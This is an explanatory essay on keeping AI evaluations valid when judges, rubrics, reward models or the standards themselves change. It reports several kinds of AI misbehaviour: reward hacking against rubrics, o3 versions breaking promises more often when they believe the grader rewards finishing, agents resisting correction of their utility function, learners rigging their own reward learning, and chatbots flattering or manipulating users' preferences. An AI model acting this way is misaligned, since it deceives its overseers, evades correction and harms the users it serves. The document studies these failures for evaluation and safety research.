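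Iacob and colleagues used the separate panels of reviewers and graders to compare agents from different epochs. A chatbot's developers would likewise need a measure that stays the same when they replace the reward model, such as ratings from the same expert panel.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

The epochs work only if the evaluator stays fixed between replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it may not if a provider updates the language model behind the evaluator. Companies that use a language model to monitor their chatbot face the same problem, because they can't tell from a drop in scores whether the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

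*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these cases using 200 answers that people have already rated. After every five new items, the current judge scores one of these anchor answers, chosen at random. The answers and human ratings never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the ratings. If the judge used to score the anchor answers 0.05 above the human ratings and now scores them 0.05 below, it has become stricter by 0.10, whether or not the chatbot has changed.

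Li runs two anytime-valid tests. One raises an alarm if the chatbot's scores fall, and the other if the gap on the anchor answers changes. A stricter judge can set off both, and the chatbot test may raise its alarm first. Li therefore waits for a set number of items, W, after an alarm about the chatbot. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the wait ends, Li concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, Li attributes the fall in scores to the chatbot.

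If only the chatbot has changed, the probability of wrongly blaming the judge is at most the anchor test's error level, which was 10% in the experiments. The probability of wrongly blaming the chatbot for a change in the judge has no such limit. That mistake happens when the anchor test detects the change too slowly, so developers can make it rarer by using more anchor answers, scoring them more often or waiting longer.

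Li tested the method on one dataset of chatbot answers and another of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with the change after the first 300. In the first experiment, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, and average scores rose by up to about 0.07. The method detected this in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and 50 of 60 with summaries. When 50 anchor answers were scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, but this was partly inevitable, because its test of the chatbot can detect only falling scores.

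In the second experiment, the judge got stricter instructions, which lowered average scores by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries. Each dataset had 120 runs with this change:

| Waiting time W | Blamed the judge, chatbot answers | Blamed the judge, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

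The method did better on summaries because the larger shift set off the anchor test sooner. In half of all these runs, the chatbot that produced the answers or summaries had also become worse, and Li still counts attributing the problem to the judge as correct. Finding a problem with the judge therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the chatbot, and the developers still have to evaluate the chatbot again once they have a judge they can trust.

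Li also repeated a z-test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. In runs where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time with chatbot answers and 67% of the time with summaries, compared with only 3% on each dataset for the anytime-valid test. A more careful traditional method, with its threshold set on separate data, had few false alarms but detected the new Gemini model in only 8% of runs with chatbot answers and 40% with summaries.

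The anchor test can miss a change that leaves the average gap the same. A judge that became stricter about code and more lenient about essays could pass, even if it now ranked many answers differently. Average scores can also understate a change: the old and new Gemini judges' average helpfulness scores differed by just 0.06, but the judges gave the same score to only 64% of the chatbot answers. Developers who deliberately replace a reward model can test for such changes directly by checking how well the old and new models predict experts' choices between pairs of answers.

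### Evaluators with very few labels

Many tasks have no benchmark with hundreds of trusted decisions. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluator from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. A search combines and revises the detectors so that their verdicts agree with a reference set of only ten items. The search also uses agreement among the detectors on unlabelled outputs. A separate anchor set, hidden from the search, serves as a check. The agents improve at the same time, guided by the evolving evaluator.

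On programming, database queries and report writing, this produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same agents achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. Without the anchors, the evaluator degenerated into a detector that found nothing useful.

The agents also learned to exploit the rubric for reports, which the evaluator's own anchors had not prevented. An independent judge detected the problem, and a single detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

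Ten items are far too few for a certificate. Even if an evaluator judged all ten fresh items correctly, the developers could conclude only that its accuracy was above 74%, at the 5% significance level. The support for this method comes from the agents' performance in these experiments.

### Rubrics that change during training

Developers also use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026) explains that a policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out, and that criteria can stop distinguishing between responses. For example, if every response cites a source, a criterion that requires a source no longer helps to choose between them.

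The model that checks the criteria can also make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions kept raising its score from a weak checker, while its score from a panel of stronger models levelled off. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak checker newly marked as met. This share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. A stronger checker reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

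Several recent methods therefore revise the rubric during training while keeping part of it fixed. *RARE* replaces only criteria that no longer distinguish between responses. *EvoRubric* (2026) scores responses on a permanent set of criteria as well as new ones. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate method, trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it for staying close to rubrics prepared beforehand. These fixed parts limit how far the evaluator can change, but they don't show that a revised rubric is at least as good as the old one. In one *EvoRubric* comparison, training with rubrics that an external method kept revising gave an average score of 53.2, barely above the 52.9 for a static rubric.

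Comparing a suspicious response with a reference response can make rubric revisions more reliable. In *CARE* (2026), a system decides whether a policy is exploiting the rubric and, if so, adds a criterion to stop it. Two language models both agreed with the system's findings in 95.2% of cases when it had a reference response and in 65.3% when it didn't. Human annotators checked 200 cases and agreed with 99.1% of the findings made with a reference response and 67.1% of those made without one.

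*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that most evolving rubrics respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. Its method simulates attempts to exploit a rubric in advance and repairs the weaknesses they expose. This could catch some problems earlier, but only those the simulation finds.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to certify the rubric. It uses changing rubrics only to diagnose an agent's weaknesses and suggest improvements to its prompts, tools and memory. It accepts a change only if the agent's success rate on a fixed set of validation tasks rises by more than five percentage points. On new tasks, the final agents averaged 53.7% with one language model and 38.0% with another, compared with 49.2% and 32.7% for the best alternatives.

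A bad rubric in this system can waste effort, but it can't make a worse agent pass more easily, because the rubric plays no part in the decision. Chen and colleagues don't calculate a confidence bound, and they reuse the validation tasks. But developers could add a proper safety test with fresh tasks, and it would remain valid however often the rubric changed. This approach requires a task with a fixed measure of success, which developers of a reward model often lack.

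### What an anchor set can miss

An anchor set can show how an evaluator performs only on the kinds of items the set contains. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) presents a method that limits how far an updated system's behaviour may differ from the old system's on any anchor item. The researchers used up to 1,280 items and state that their check doesn't certify behaviour beyond them. If the anchor items are a random sample, developers can draw conclusions about average performance on similar items, but not about the worst case or new kinds of behaviour.

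Training a policy against a new evaluator tends to produce new kinds of behaviour, such as the AI-written papers. Developers can handle these cases by labelling fresh outputs from the latest policy and adding them to the anchor set. They must then rescore the old evaluator too, so that both evaluators are tested on the same items.

A policy that adapts to its grader is harder to deal with. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one trying to do what they want, so an ordinary test with that grader can't distinguish the two.

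The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

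| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Under a grader it believed valued honesty, the late version would have seemed more honest than the early one. The test covered particular tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released in this form, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in finished products. But it shows that a model can do well under one grader and badly under another without any change in its abilities.

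The Red Queen system treats its recorded program test results as independent of the code reviewer, which is reasonable if a coder behaves the same way under every reviewer. If a coder adjusted its work to what it expected the current reviewer to approve, its earlier test results might not predict its results under the next reviewer, and the developers would have to rerun those tests too.

A better evaluator may not undo what a policy learned from a worse one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a policy that already exploited three loopholes in its reward. When two of them were closed without telling the policy, it concentrated on the third. When the reward was corrected, the policy largely stopped exploiting loopholes. But when asked directly, it still reasoned about exploits as strongly as before, which is consistent with how quickly the exploitation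 returned. A certificate issued for the policy while the correct reward was in use would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover a later reward model with a new loophole.

Labels can also go out of date. In 2017, labelers would correctly have preferred "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa" as the name of South Africa's president. If the developers kept that item in the anchor set, they would now count a reward model as wrong for scoring the correct answer higher. If a method requires good results on every anchor item, even one outdated item can block a useful update.

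Li recommends periodically refreshing the anchor labels and calculating a new baseline. When developers correct a label, they should rescore both the old and new evaluators on the corrected set, since comparing one evaluator's old score with the other's new score would mix two measures. The evaluators can score the same items again without further human work. Correcting a label is uncontroversial when a fact has changed, such as the president's name, because everyone can agree on the new label.

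## What if the standard itself changes?

Developers who refit a reward model or correct an outdated label still agree about what a good answer is. Sometimes they change their minds about that too. Suppose the developers of a chatbot used to value agreeable answers and now value candid ones. They have two chatbots, and so many expert ratings that they know the average scores almost exactly:

| Chatbot | Old standard (agreeableness) | New standard (candour) |
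|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, now in service | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Switching to the candid chatbot loses 0.2 points by the old standard, which measures agreeableness, and gains 0.5 by the new one, which measures candour. More data can't settle whether the switch is an improvement, because neither score is in doubt. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.5 doesn't settle it either, because someone first has to decide how to weigh agreeableness against candour. Certificates based on an independent measure of quality require that measure to stay the same through the change, and this case has no such measure.

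The developers could judge the switch by the old standard, by the new one, by both together, or by some third standard or procedure.

### Judging by the old standard

The candid chatbot fails by the old standard. Judging by that standard protects whatever the developers originally cared about, and a mathematical argument supports this rule. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, which scores each moment from 0 to 1. In their example, the agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning, but a bug lets it enter a command that makes its utility function always return 1.

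Whether the agent enters the command depends on which function it uses to judge the future. If it uses its current function and can predict the effects of the change, it will foresee that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy, it makes only changes that leave its actions just as good by the original function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an earlier version of this result and notes that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must judge any rewrite of its utility function by the current one.

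But the rule also blocks corrections. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the first utility function wrongly and try to fix it, the agent will resist. If they planned to refine the function as the agent learned more, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. The proof measures success by the original function throughout, and the researchers concede that protecting a bad function is little comfort. A chatbot's developers would face the same problem in their safety test. If the old standard counts flattery as quality, a new version that differs only in flattering less will fail, and a larger sample will make that failure more certain.

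### Judging by the new standard

The candid chatbot easily passes by the new standard, and the developers may be right to release it. But this rule puts no limit on what the new standard can be. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to make its function return 1 forever, because that gives the highest possible total. The chess agent would therefore enter the command and no longer care whether it won.

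Every policy is perfect by some standard. For any policy that doesn't act at random, one such standard is a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. If developers may pick the standard after seeing the candidate, they can always find one that it meets, and the certificate will be correct but worthless.

Developers can prevent the crudest abuse, tailoring the new standard to a favoured candidate, by fixing the standard before they choose a candidate. A pass is then evidence about the candidate, but it doesn't show whether candour is a better aim than agreeableness.

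### Requiring both standards to agree

The developers could instead require a new chatbot to be no worse than the current one by either standard. In the example, the agreeable chatbot would stay in service. But if the candid one had been in service, it would have stayed too, because switching to the agreeable one loses 0.5 by the new standard. When the standards conflict, this rule keeps whichever chatbot is already in service.

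The rule is less strict when it applies only to averages. Suppose the standards conflict on 1% of prompts, where the new chatbot's answers are worse by 0.5 under the old standard and better under the new one. On the other 99%, its answers are better by 0.01 under both. By the old standard, the average change is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.0049,

so the chatbot passes. A chatbot with only the corrected answers would fail, with a change of −0.005. A correction can therefore depend on unrelated improvements that the developers happen to release with it. Requiring no loss on any prompt would block both versions.

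Checking both standards doesn't prevent drift either. Suppose the developers revise their standard every year, and each new chatbot must do at least as well as the last by both the outgoing and incoming standards.

| Chatbot | Year 1 standard | Year 2 standard | Year 3 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Q replaces P when the year 2 standard comes in, and it is better than P by the standards of years 1 and 2. R then replaces Q, and it is better than Q by the standards of years 2 and 3. But by the year 1 standard, R scores 3 and P scored 5. This decline happens because nobody applies the year 1 standard to R. All the test results are correct, and no test allows any loss, whereas quality declined in the medical software described earlier because each test allowed a small loss.

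A standard can change greatly over many revisions even if each version is very similar to the last. Suppose a standard is a weighted sum of candour and warmth, which vary equally and independently among chatbots. If each revision rotates the weights by 10 degrees in the same direction, scores under successive standards have a correlation of cos 10°, or 0.985. After nine revisions, the correlation with the original standard is zero. After 18, it is −1, so the best chatbot by the original standard is the worst by the new one.

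Developers could stop the drift by keeping every past standard in the test, and that test would have rejected R. But then each revision could only add requirements, and a mistake in the year 1 standard would be permanent. Developers could instead keep a short list of requirements fixed and let the rest change, if they can agree on what belongs on the list.

### When a policy can steer what it learns

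The standard can also change through learning, for example when developers regularly refit a reward model to users' ratings. The policy may then affect the standard later used to judge it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time.

In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A successful banker earns a reward of 10 and a successful doctor earns 1. The outcome depends on what the parents would answer:

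| Parents' answers | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, banker or doctor with equal probability | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, each banker or doctor with equal probability | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

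A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected result of the learning. If h is a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R|h] is the average reward function the agent would hold after it, then

sum over h of P(h|π) × E[R|h]

must be the same for every policy π, and the same must hold from any later point in the history.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires the environment μ to fix the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that the agent's actions can only reveal facts about μ:

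P(R|h) = sum over μ of P(R|μ) × P(μ|h).

Independent answers fail this condition. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No single fact about that world can make both true, so asking creates the goal instead of discovering it.

In the riggable case, the child picks the easier goal by asking the mother. Suppose asking her now reduces the reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the father would be better by 1 under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, so the child gives up reward by either standard in order to be judged by the easier one.

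Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

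Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy in which the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, whatever it actually does. They compared this with ordinary learning in a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

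| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, own estimate | Ordinary learner, true reward | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother was certain to say banker, the ordinary learner still walked over to ask her, because only a spoken answer could change its reward function. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided them and took the money while half of its reward function was still a banker's. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer.

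The true rewards in this table depend on the researchers' choice to treat the mother as the authority. Neither property shows that a learned reward is right. A process that always chose banking, whatever anyone said, would be uninfluenceable, and so would one that accurately learned the opinions of a badly chosen panel. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers must decide a great deal in advance, which makes later corrections harder.

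Developers can test for one kind of rigging by randomly assigning 500 people to use the current chatbot for a month and another 500 to use a candidate, then having everyone judge the same pairs of answers. Suppose 52% of the first group and 60% of the second prefer the more flattering answers. The standard error of this difference is about 3 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The candidate is changing the judgements that will train its own reward model. The test can't show which group's judgements are better.

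### People whose preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem from the side of the person being influenced. In its model, a person's beliefs, emotions and preferences determine their reward function, and the AI's actions can change them. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

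Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 under his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 under his new preferences. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Showing him such material is always the better choice under his later preferences, but never under his original ones.

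Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can also lead to unwanted influence. Derek wants to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He then dislikes the life, which has a reward of −10 per step under his new preferences, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. This makes the earlier result about utility functions less reassuring, because an agent that leaves its own goal alone may still change the people whose preferences the goal was meant to serve. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function, the system will keep him that way. Refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob will keep asking for the same material.

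Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They liken the usual training from human feedback to judging a chatbot by people's final preferences, since people compare responses after reading them. This rewards the chatbot for winning people over by flattery or by hiding information.

Their own proposal accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome, such as some kinds of teaching. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The researchers suggest such a result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

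Another objective uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI, much like the counterfactual remedy for the child. This avoids locking in people's initial preferences, but it excludes any improvements an AI could have helped them make. An AI with this objective can also still push Derek into poetry.

The scores alone may not be enough to identify the right standard, which is the most important point for guarantees. If the AI had exposed Bob to music lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the scores could be identical, and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

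### Appealing to a third standard

People who disagree about agreeableness and candour may still agree on an outcome that matters, such as whether users make better decisions six months later. If both standards were attempts to measure that outcome, the developers can use it as the fixed measure in an ordinary test. Otherwise, the dispute is then about which outcome to use, and why six months matters more than a week or ten years.

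Developers can use a procedure instead of a measure to judge a change to the standard. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the company's published rules, and the company made changes based on some of the disagreements. If 55% of 1,000 randomly chosen people prefer a revision, the lower confidence bound is 52.4% at the 5% level, so the developers can certify majority support. But the survey can't establish that a majority is enough, or whose votes should count.

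The procedure may also depend on the models it governs. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models, and credits several of those models as contributors. That credit doesn't show that the models steered the document in their own favour, but developers can't assume that the process is uninfluenceable if one generation of models helps to write the standard for the next.

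### A revision of published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision on 27 October 2025 extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. It also added a section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The new section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it.

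OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the revision as making longstanding goals more explicit. On that view, the standard stayed the same and its wording became clearer. But for a user who wants the chatbot as a close companion, the revision changes what counts as a good answer.

The company had already updated GPT-5, its default chatbot model, earlier that month. It tested the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and clinicians compared the new version with the older GPT-4o:

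| Conversations about | August version complied | October version complied | Clinicians' reduction in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

Even the smallest gain in compliance, 14 points, is far too large to be due to chance. But these scores measure both versions against the new standard, using automated graders that apply OpenAI's detailed guides to desired behaviour. OpenAI also used these guides to train the model, so some of the gain may come from over-optimisation.

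The clinicians' ratings are closer to a third standard, although some of the clinicians had also written ideal answers or advised the company. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of judgements. They compared the October version with GPT-4o, so their ratings can't separate changes made after August from earlier ones. The announcement gives no scores under the earlier guidance, so we can't tell from it whether the new version would have met the old standard.

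Some claims about the revision are open to statistical tests, and others are decisions:

| Claim | Test or decision? |
|---|---|
| The new version follows the new guidance more often | Test: grade both versions by the new text |
| The new version is no worse by the old guidance | Test: grade both versions by the old text |
| Automated graders apply the guidance as clinicians would | Test: compare their verdicts on a fresh random sample |
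| People who use the new version become less isolated | Test: a randomised trial with an agreed measure of isolation |
| Reducing reliance matters more than a user's wish for a companion | Decision |
| Users should not be able to override the guidance | Decision, though its effects are testable |
| Clinicians are the right people to judge, and this much disagreement is acceptable | Decision |

The trial of isolation would be expensive, but users' ratings are a poor substitute. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that some violations are hard to notice and people may not recognise when a model has manipulated them.

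OpenAI accepts that some of these choices are not technical, arguing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence alone can't determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make. Any employee may propose a change to the rules, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The broad goals at the top of the Model Spec don't settle these choices either. They include empowering users, preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage, so somebody must still decide how to balance them.

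Revising a standard makes it harder to measure progress over time. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering all the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. They expect part of this increase to come from changes made to the Spec after the older models were trained, though OpenAI calls this effect small.

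Grading both models by an earlier version of the rules would measure the effect directly. Suppose the older model scored 80% under the old rules and the newer one 84%. The gain would be 4 points by the old standard and 17 by the new one. Both figures could be accurate, and choosing one as the true measure of progress would mean choosing a standard. To grade by the old rules, the researchers would have to rewrite the prompts and grading notes for every clause that had changed.

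The same check would guard against changing the rules to fit the model. When training teaches a model to break the rules, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the rules. Changing the rules may be right if they were badly written. But if the company deletes a clause that its model often violates, compliance rises even if every answer stays the same. Grading the unchanged model by both versions of the rules would show how much of the rise came from the edit.
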